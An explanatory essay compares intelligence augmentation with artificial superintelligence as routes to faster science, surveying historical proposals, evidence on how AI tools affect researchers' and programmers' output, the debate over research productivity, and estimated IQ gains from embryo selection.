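# Intelligence augmentation versus artificial superintelligence as routes to faster scientific progress

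## What are the two routes, and what counts as faster progress?

Scientific research depends on reasoning ability, and there are two broad proposals for adding to it. Intelligence augmentation means using tools, methods, training or biological change to help people work out and discover more, while people keep directing the work. The other is to build an artificial superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and have it do the research. Both ideas date from the early decades of computing, and at least one founder of the augmentation approach expected it to be a temporary stage.

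### Where the two ideas come from

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, gives the classic definition of augmentation: "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it as far as his needs require, and to solve it. This includes understanding a problem faster and solving one that previously seemed insoluble. In Engelbart's example, an architect designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the hillside, looks up catalog data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes all the design decisions. Engelbart wanted to improve the person and the tools together, along with the language, methods and training that go with them.

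Two years earlier, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) had proposed a closer partnership, in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers do the routine work in between. Licklider had kept a log of his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and converting other people's data into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He did not expect the partnership to last forever, and conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions in the end. He guessed that people would need five years to develop the partnership and would use it for fifteen, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

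The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow and people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. By 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By his definition, such a machine would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

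In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, in contrast to AI, and thought it very likely the easier route, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He also expected advances in either approach to help the other.

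"Augmentation" covers both Engelbart's architect, an ordinary person with a very good workstation, and Vinge's amplified human, who may end up as far beyond us as Good's machine. Arguments that hold for the workstation don't automatically apply to the enhanced brain.

### From tool to AI scientist

Several groups have tried to put in order the many arrangements between an unaided researcher and a machine that does everything. *From Automation to Autonomy* (2025), a survey of language models in science, has three levels: Tool, Analyst and Scientist. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five, from L0 (no AI) to L4 (autonomous AI), and sorts systems by who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to validate the result. The table shows a similar, simplified scale.

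| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who does the work | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Person | AI, for one bounded task | Person |
| AI assistant | Person | Person, with AI help along the way | Person |
| Supervised AI agent | Person, who also sets the plan | AI, over many steps | Person, at intervals |
| AI scientist | AI, or a person in outline only | AI | Mostly AI |

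An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes agents that work under a researcher's supervision. The researcher starts with an idea, a plan and a list of what has already failed. The agent then runs one experiment after another without waiting for approval, following rules such as changing one variable at a time. The researcher periodically reads its reports and adjusts the priorities. A known weakness is that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacked detail.

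This is the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher*, but on the scale in *AutoResearch AI* it looks more like L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". AI-led research begins only at L3, where a system coordinates large parts of a project and produces credible results without routine human checking of each step. In May 2026 *AutoResearch AI* placed most current practice at L1 and L2. The organizers of ICML's *AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, complained that "we cannot separate marketing from milestones" because systems of widely different autonomy are all called "AI scientist".

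A good test of whether a system augments people or replaces them is whether the person could still redirect the work, or reject the result, for reasons of their own. This is a better test than whether a human is involved somewhere in the process. Licklider already knew of automated military and information systems in which the remaining operators "are there more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the engineers had failed to automate. A mathematician who approves proofs she can't follow has stopped directing the research, even if the official workflow still includes "human review". The supervised agent is the ambiguous case on this test, because the same software can augment a researcher who reads its reports critically and replace one who doesn't.

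How much a system does alone is also separate from how able it is. An AI scientist could carry out whole projects unaided and do them badly. A system can also be superhuman at one task and useless at every other. Chess programs are the standard example, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites IBM's Deep Blue as the model of narrow competence. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and "not competent at anything else". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore reserves "superintelligence" for superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains, and explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

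The augmentation route can include machines that outperform people. AlphaFold predicts protein structures more accurately than the most capable scientists, but a biologist who asks it for a structure and then decides what to do next is using an AI tool. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, goes further. It counts systems with general abilities competitive with a human's as "Tool AI" if human control is guaranteed, and gives "augmented intelligence" as a related term.

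### Three measures of progress

"Faster scientific progress" can mean at least three things. One is more research output, such as papers, proofs or patents per year. Another is more problems solved, meaning open questions that now have a correct answer. A third is better outcomes in the world, such as cures, higher crop yields or greater economic productivity. People often switch between these meanings as if an increase in one implied an increase in the others.

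Individual scientists can produce more while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists who use AI with scientists who don't. The figures here are from the version published in *Nature*, which covers 41.3 million papers, as reported in UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent fall in the range of topics studied and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues measured range by representing papers as points in a space where similar papers lie close together, then checking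 how wide an area a sample of them spans. They interpret the results as a sign that AI currently draws people toward popular existing problems rather than new ones.

Scientists who adopt new tools early may well have been more productive anyway, so the threefold difference in papers is not an estimate of how much AI would help a given scientist. Still, it shows how the number of papers could rise steeply while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

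Scientists can also solve a problem without improving outcomes. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives a hypothetical case in which plant breeders develop a run of excellent new seed varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or don't want the risk, so yields don't rise.

Understanding is another aim, and none of the three measures captures it. A proof or a prediction can answer a question correctly without anyone learning why the answer is true.

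### The baseline: more researchers, steady growth

To say that either route speeds science up, one needs to know how fast it was going. The best-known answer is discouraging. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Both the growth rate and the number of researchers can be roughly observed, and dividing the first by the second gives research productivity. The leading example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Asterisk, transistor density grew about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity must have fallen by about 7 percent a year. US crop yields show the same pattern. They have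 grown steadily at around 1.5 percent a year, while research effort has risen between sixfold and 24-fold depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has grown twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

It is easy to misread this as a claim that researchers have become less capable. A common way to write the underlying model is

dA/dt = δ × H × A^(1−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, H the number of researchers, δ a constant, and β a measure of how much harder discovery gets as the stock grows. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × H × A^(−β). If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If β is above zero, growth slows unless H keeps rising. The chip figures imply a β of roughly 0.2 (7 percent growth in researchers against 35 percent in density). With a β that low, each researcher today adds far more transistors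 to a chip than a predecessor did in 1971, but a smaller percentage.

A fall of 7 percent a year halves research productivity in about ten years. A tool that doubled every chip researcher's productivity would therefore offset about a decade of decline, which is a large gain but would not permanently change the pace of progress.

One explanation for why discovery might get harder is that people are born knowing nothing, so they have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”*, Jones (2008) adds to Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants that "one must first climb up their backs". (This is Benjamin Jones, not Bloom's coauthor Charles Jones.) New researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones gives the example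 of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

Jones tested this on US patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Specialization, measured by how rarely solo inventors switched fields between patents, rose by about 6 percent per decade. The age figures are the weakest of these, because Jones could find birth dates for only some inventors, who weren't a random sample.

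If the burden of knowledge is a large part of the problem, AI might relieve it by letting one person draw on expertise that previously required a team. In *AI and the Research Team*, Johan Fourie followed 2,279 lead investigators and found no detectable effect of AI on the size of their teams through 2025. This is weak evidence against the idea, because few researchers used coding agents until the very end of that year. Fourie also notes that in mathematics, one person directing an AI system can already complete work that used to need collaborators.

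Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recently challenged this discouraging baseline in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which depends on much else. They counted ideas more directly, by matching US patents to census records of firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the period, and so did patents that later inventions built on. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending went with about 2.6 percent more patents; by 2016, it went with about 4.8 percent more. These are correlations within firms, and even the later figure means that doubling the budget goes with only about 40 percent more patents. The link between a firm's patents and its growth held steady or strengthened, while the growth that patents don't account for declined.

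Two other studies raise challenges. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, also finds that research has become more effective at raising productivity, but that the gains don't last as long because new ideas make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), as summarized by Fort and colleagues, attribute the fall in average research productivity to changes in who becomes a researcher as more people leave production for research. They expect the fall to be temporary.

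Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since the ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented and could be getting scarcer. Their criticism is also weaker against the semiconductor evidence than against the economy-wide evidence. Chip density is an engineering result, so slow adoption by customers doesn't obviously explain why each further doubling takes so many more engineers.

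The dispute bears on both routes. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy is more and better researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the obstacle comes after discovery, and a great increase in research ability, human or artificial, could produce many inventions but change how people live much less.

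## How do AI tools help scientists, and how much more do they get done?

AI tools save researchers time on many steps of their work, but there is far less evidence that researchers make more discoveries as a result. The best measurements come from programming, where the number of code changes per person has risen much more than the amount of finished software. In the natural sciences, the evidence is mostly surveys and counts of papers. The one study that seemed to count discoveries in a working laboratory turned out to be untrustworthy.

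### Improving the person and the tools together

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) named four things that extend a person's native abilities. Artifacts are physical objects, including computers. Language is both the concepts a person uses to picture the world and the symbols for them. Methodology is the procedures a person follows to solve problems, and training makes the other three usable. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system (a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained) and wanted researchers to redesign it as a whole.

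His reason was that people solve complex problems in small steps, and changing one step alters what is worth doing at the others. He imagined, before word processors existed, a typewriter with a stylus that could copy lines out of earlier drafts. It would reduce retyping, and by making text easy to rearrange, it would also let a writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them later, keep more elaborate working files, and so handle a more complicated argument. Measuring only typing speed would miss most of the gain. A writer who bought the machine but kept the old habits would only type faster.

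Engelbart also thought that the first people to augment should be those who build the tools, because better tools would make them better at building the next ones. He called this strategy bootstrapping. In the 1960s, his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute wrote software for editing and linking documents, then used it for its own plans and programs. Bootstrapping resembles Good's "explosion", in which machines design better machines, but each round depends on people, who have to learn the new tool and change how they work before the next round can start.

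### AI as a way of searching

A more recent account comes from three economists. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through enormous numbers of possible combinations, and AI as a tool that predicts which ones are worth trying. They divide a project into four stages and multiply them together:

research productivity = question generation × idea generation × design × testing

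Each term stands for the team's productivity at that stage. The running example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein.

When scientists are looking for questions to study, AI can reveal patterns they wouldn't see unaided. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who started from the fact that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial, though nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered mug shots to make release more likely, and people then compared the pairs and said what had changed. They named how well-groomed the defendant was and how "full-faced". The second feature would have been very hard to spot in real photographs, but people had to put it into words. Mullainathan and Rambachan use a neural network to find cases that contradict an existing theory, such as the standard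 economic theory of choice under risk. A researcher has to supply the theory and decide which anomalies are interesting.

The idea stage is where the mathematics comes in. If there are A existing ideas, they can be combined in 2^A − 1 ways. Twenty ideas already give more than a million combinations, far too many to examine. The model therefore assumes that a team can search only an effective space J:

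J = ((2^A)^φ − 1) / φ

Here φ measures how strongly the searchable space grows with the total. As φ approaches zero, J approaches A × ln 2, or about 0.69 × A. With twenty ideas, the team looks at about fourteen combinations out of the million. If each has a small chance b of being good enough to pursue, the chance of finding a usable idea is 1 − e^(−bJ), which is roughly bJ. Judgment decides which fourteen the team looks at and whether any of them is good enough. A tool helps at this stage if it raises b by pointing the team to a better fourteen. (The economists chose these assumptions so that the result would be proportional to A, as in standard growth models. The formula isn't evidence of how real searches scale.)

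They think AI has helped most at the design stage, where the possibilities are too complex for people to survey but there is plenty of data to train a model, as with AlphaFold. In testing, AI can help choose subjects, analyze results or run robots.

Human judgment stays in the model throughout. Agrawal and colleagues define judgment as the ability to evaluate what matters about a situation, practically and ethically, including a feel for context, analogies and what might cause what. They assume it will remain hard for AI for about ten years, but don't rule out machines acquiring it later. Because this is an assumption, the model can't be used to show that people will stay necessary.

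AI has been compared to the microscope. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that only practice teaches a microscopist to tell a real structure from a flaw in the slide. Engelbart would have counted this practice as training, and researchers have had little training in AI so far. In a 2025 survey of researchers cited by Aiken et al. (2026), 58 percent used AI tools, up from 37 percent a year earlier, but only 27 percent thought they had adequate training in them.

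The multiplication in the formula implies that doubling productivity at any one stage doubles the output of the whole project, however slow the other stages are. This is reasonable if AI improves the quality of what one stage passes to the next. For example, if twice as many of the proposed molecules bind, the same number of tests yields twice as many successes. But if AI only increases the number of proposed molecules, the extra ones wait for testing. Much of the disagreement about AI tools is over which of these is happening.

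### Hours saved

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day. The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, also drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. Scientists use the general models mainly for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and the specialized ones for prediction, classification and generating data.

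OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the model what to investigate, while those who already had a question usually asked it to criticize or refine the question. After about a third of their requests, scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. Most of this is augmentation in the sense used here, since the scientist can still redirect or reject the work, but asking a model what to investigate is a less clear case.

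AI tools may not save time on the tasks that delay a project. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the study shows that researchers turn to AI mainly for work it is already good at, rather than for the problems they find most difficult. All three of these studies come from companies that sell the tools.

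People can also badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial by the AI evaluation group METR, recounted by Dubach in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed they had been 20 percent faster. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgment still matters because the survey of 637 scientists relies on the same kind of estimate.

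The time AI tools save is hard to measure partly because it is unclear what to count. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes a "stopwatch view", which counts time saved during the task itself, from a "ledger view", which compares the whole workflow with and without the tool, up to the point where somebody uses the result. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost minutes bandaging his throat. Some of the time a tool appears to save is instead spent later, for instance by the person who finds the writer's mistake.

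In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent report spending more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent report spending more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with a little over five.

Other researchers may not check AI output at all. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) covers 33 exchanges that three teams had with AI while working under time pressure. The teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none. They recorded no decision for the other 27, and one team wrote that it had no time to take in the AI's results and make informed choices about them. The sample is tiny, and a missing decision doesn't prove that nobody read the output.

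### More papers

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. AI users still published more when the researchers compared scientists whose early careers looked similar, which partly answers the objection that they were more productive anyway. The researchers conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. But scientists with similar early careers may later differ in funding or ambition, so the size of AI's contribution is still unknown.

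The threefold gap in this study mostly describes scientists who used machine learning as a research method. The papers go back to 1980, only 0.75 percent of them used AI, and the most common AI methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques much older than chatbots.

Teams that used AI were 19 percent smaller. They averaged 1.99 junior members instead of 2.89, a much larger difference than among established scientists. Junior scientists who adopted AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. Still, researchers develop judgment by first working on other people's projects, so if AI is shrinking teams, the augmentation route could end up with fewer of the experienced people it depends on. The evidence that AI shrinks teams is mixed, because Fourie found no detectable effect when he followed the same lead investigators over time.

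A 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints to see how recent language models affect research output. According to the summary in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on researchers' field and background. The rise was largest in the social sciences and humanities and among people who aren't native speakers of English, which suggests that much of the gain is in writing. Help with writing is useful because good results sometimes go unpublished when researchers lack fluent English, but it isn't the same as finding more results. Researchers also seem doubtful about quality. In the survey cited by Aiken et al., only 22 percent of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

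### The materials study

MIT has disowned a paper that once seemed to provide much better evidence than this. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. The paper described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and product innovation supposedly rose by 17 percent. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the research as a whole, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

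The loss of this paper removed several kinds of evidence. Introducing the tool in random order would have dealt with the problem that keen or productive scientists adopt tools first. The paper counted materials instead of publications, and followed them through to patents and products. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, supposedly because the best were better at telling which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. That finding was the kind of evidence needed to support a theory built on human judgment.

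After MIT's disavowal, this source no longer supports the 44 percent figure or the claim about the best scientists, but that doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. None of the studies of scientists described above can replace this source, because they measure hours, messages or papers and didn't assign the tools at random.

### Programmers: from code to software

Programming is easier to study because software platforms record nearly every step. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (bundles of proposed code changes that colleagues review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3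 a month, a factor of 2.09.

AI probably accounts for only part of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average effects of roughly 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these estimates are too low because both methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI.

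The developers don't seem to have gamed the target, since splitting up their work would have made their pull requests smaller, and they got larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 percent, and most of the rest of the gain came as developers accumulated experience with it. Engelbart would have expected this, though busy developers also use AI more because they write more code. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The gain was 44 percent in newer projects but only 12 percent, and statistically uncertain, in code begun before 2022. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so He and colleagues regard the company as a best case.

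Its reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with twice as many. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on about 21 percent, down from about 39 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which counts in favor of the new arrangement, although reversals are a crude measure of trouble and miss code that works but is hard to maintain. It's also unclear how much a reviewer who approves twice as many changes without comment is still directing the work.

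In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to software that people can install. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

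| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step toward the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages where people still review, combine and launch the work. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages, so they limit the overall gain much more than they would under the formula that multiplies the stages of research together.

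Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users are slow to find them, and the data don't show which. The researchers had no data on software that companies build for internal use, and they warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, since generative AI is most advanced in programming.

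A 30 percent increase in releases is still large for a tool that most people adopted within the past few years. But if the same increase carried over to chip research, where research productivity falls by about 7 percent a year, it would offset a little under four years of decline.

### Queues in the laboratory

Scientists report a problem similar to the software company's trouble with review. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that close to a third of respondents in the physical sciences and engineering named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. In *AI won't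 fix a broken system*, Requarth uses a borrowed comparison to describe the problem as adding lanes to a highway without doing anything about the tollbooth.

The survey recruited its scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent users of AI, who would have the longest lists of untested ideas. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a month does better choosing from two hundred candidates than from twenty, provided it has some idea which are promising. The gain then comes from the quality of the experiments instead of their quantity, as in the formula. The weak point is the assumption that the laboratory can recognize promising candidates. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey had not assessed the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects most are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI could help rank them by feasibility,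 novelty and expected value, but someone still has to decide how to weigh an easy, minor experiment against an expensive one that might matter a great deal.

Another response is to use AI on the bottleneck itself. Demirer, in an interview with MIT Sloan, recommends finding where people spend too much of their time and using AI there, as the software company did when it automated review. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, calls validation the biggest question for policymakers and science funders as AI agents begin to propose hypotheses. How much AI can speed up validation depends on the field. Researchers whose tests run on a computer can speed up the whole cycle if they have good data and can afford the computing, but in the physical sciences, checking the model's answer often means doing the experiment.

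A second AI model won't catch many of the first one's mistakes if both tend to make the same ones. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites research from 2025 in which the errors of leading models from four companies had correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. The researchers attributed this to overlap in the text the companies used for training.

### Crowding into the same topics

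Even if every scientist gets more done, science gains less when they all work on the same things. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found among AI papers appeared in all six disciplines they examined and in more than 70 percent of over two hundred subfields. They tested several explanations and found that AI research concentrates where data is plentiful. A topic's popularity, its earlier impact and funders' priorities had almost nothing to do with where scientists adopted AI.

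The 4.63 percent figure compares batches of AI papers with batches of other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. A new cluster of papers in a data-rich area takes work away from other areas only if its authors would otherwise have worked there. Some of them probably would have, but this figure alone can't show it.

Other studies disagree about whether research topics are narrowing across science. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that, in most fields, the five most popular topics made up a share of AI papers 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. AI papers also had higher retraction rates. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from before and after language models arrived, and found that topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Diversity appeared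 to drop in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared after excluding 105 stock phrases, which suggests that the papers had become more alike mainly in format rather than in subject. Only computer science showed a clear decline, as researchers converged on deep learning and generative AI.

Scientists report both effects. Most in the Google survey said AI had given them more access to insights from other disciplines and made research agendas broader and more ambitious. About half also said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. These answers are compatible, because a chemist may use AI to read more widely and still choose projects where AI makes quick results likely.

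*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in gaps between things people already know, and whether it narrows research depends on how capable it is. Weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only when AI passes some threshold of capability. If Gans is right, the crowding into familiar areas is due to the present generation of tools, and better ones would reverse it. However, the model also implies that very capable AI can spread exploration so widely that knowledge becomes thin in any one area, and growth may slow even though each scientist is more productive.

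## Could people themselves be made much more intelligent?

A stronger form of augmentation than AI tools would change people themselves, through embryo selection, gene editing, brain-computer interfaces or drugs. This is closer to Vinge's amplified human than to Engelbart's architect. Genetic methods might eventually produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but in 2026 clinics can offer a few IQ points at best, for children who won't start doing research until about 2050.

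### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence very slightly. Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can add up the estimated effects of the variants in a person's genome to get a polygenic score, which predicts how intelligent that person will be relative to others. Couples who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) often have several embryos, so a clinic can take a few cells from each, compute the scores and implant the embryo with the highest score.

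The average benefit is the product of two numbers:

expected gain = expected best of n draws × spread of predicted scores among siblings

The first number depends only on the shape of the bell curve. On average, the best of two random draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five is 1.16, the best of ten is 1.54, and the best of a thousand is 3.24. Going from ten embryos to a thousand therefore only about doubles the gain.

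The best-known estimate of the gain from embryo selection comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to a 2016 blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children*, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, compared with 15 in the whole population. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then give an expected gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, if geneticists knew the effect of every common variant that matters.

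Real scores capture only part of this. If a score correlates at r with intelligence, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × r IQ points across the population. Siblings have half the population's genetic variance, so the standard deviation among them is 15 × r / √2.

The gain depends on the value of r within families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly picked up the advantages of growing up in a well-off family, which can't help parents choose between their embryos. One of the strongest scores now available comes from a company that keeps its method secret. The company tested the score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 pairs of American siblings, and found a correlation within families of about 0.45 after correcting for the imprecision of short intelligence tests. That gives a spread of 4.8 points and a gain of 7.3 points from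 ten embryos. Without the correction, the British correlation is 0.355 and the gain is 5.8 points.

A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the ceiling at about 6 IQ points. For comparison, a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The essay uses a large sibling study's estimate that even an ideal polygenic score could explain only 14 percent of the variation in IQ. The scores available when the essay appeared explained 4.9 percent. Gwern's 2016–2017 cost-benefit analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the ceiling at about 9 points because it assumed that common genetic variants could explain at least 33 percent of the variation.

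| Assumption about the score | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every common variant known (Shulman and Bostrom) | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 33 percent of variation explained (Gwern's ceiling) | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Company's score, corrected for test error | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 14 percent explained (sceptical ceiling) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
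| 4.9 percent explained (earlier score) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The company's and the sceptic's estimates are closer than they look. Before correcting for test error, the company's figure is just below the sceptic's ceiling, and the correction accounts for most of the remaining gap. The correction is reasonable because an embryo's genes affect the child's ability, not the errors in a later test, but its size depends on how unreliable one thinks the tests are.

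IVF itself reduces the gain much more. Gwern puts the typical number of embryos at about five, and some of these are lost in storage, fail to implant or miscarry. A theoretical gain of about 3 points fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 when calculated with data from two groups of real patients. The same losses would reduce the 7 points predicted from the company's score to perhaps 1 to 1.5.

The first baby from an embryo selected with polygenic scores was born in mid-2020, according to Gwern, so even the oldest of these children are too young to show how selection affects adult ability. Parents also want things besides a high IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight discusses why most of them don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

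### Many generations in a dish

Embryo selection becomes powerful if it can be repeated without waiting for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, cross those to make new embryos, and start again. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130, though the true figures would be lower because useful variation runs out. They expected ordinary selection to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over 50 years, and iterated selection to allow very large changes.

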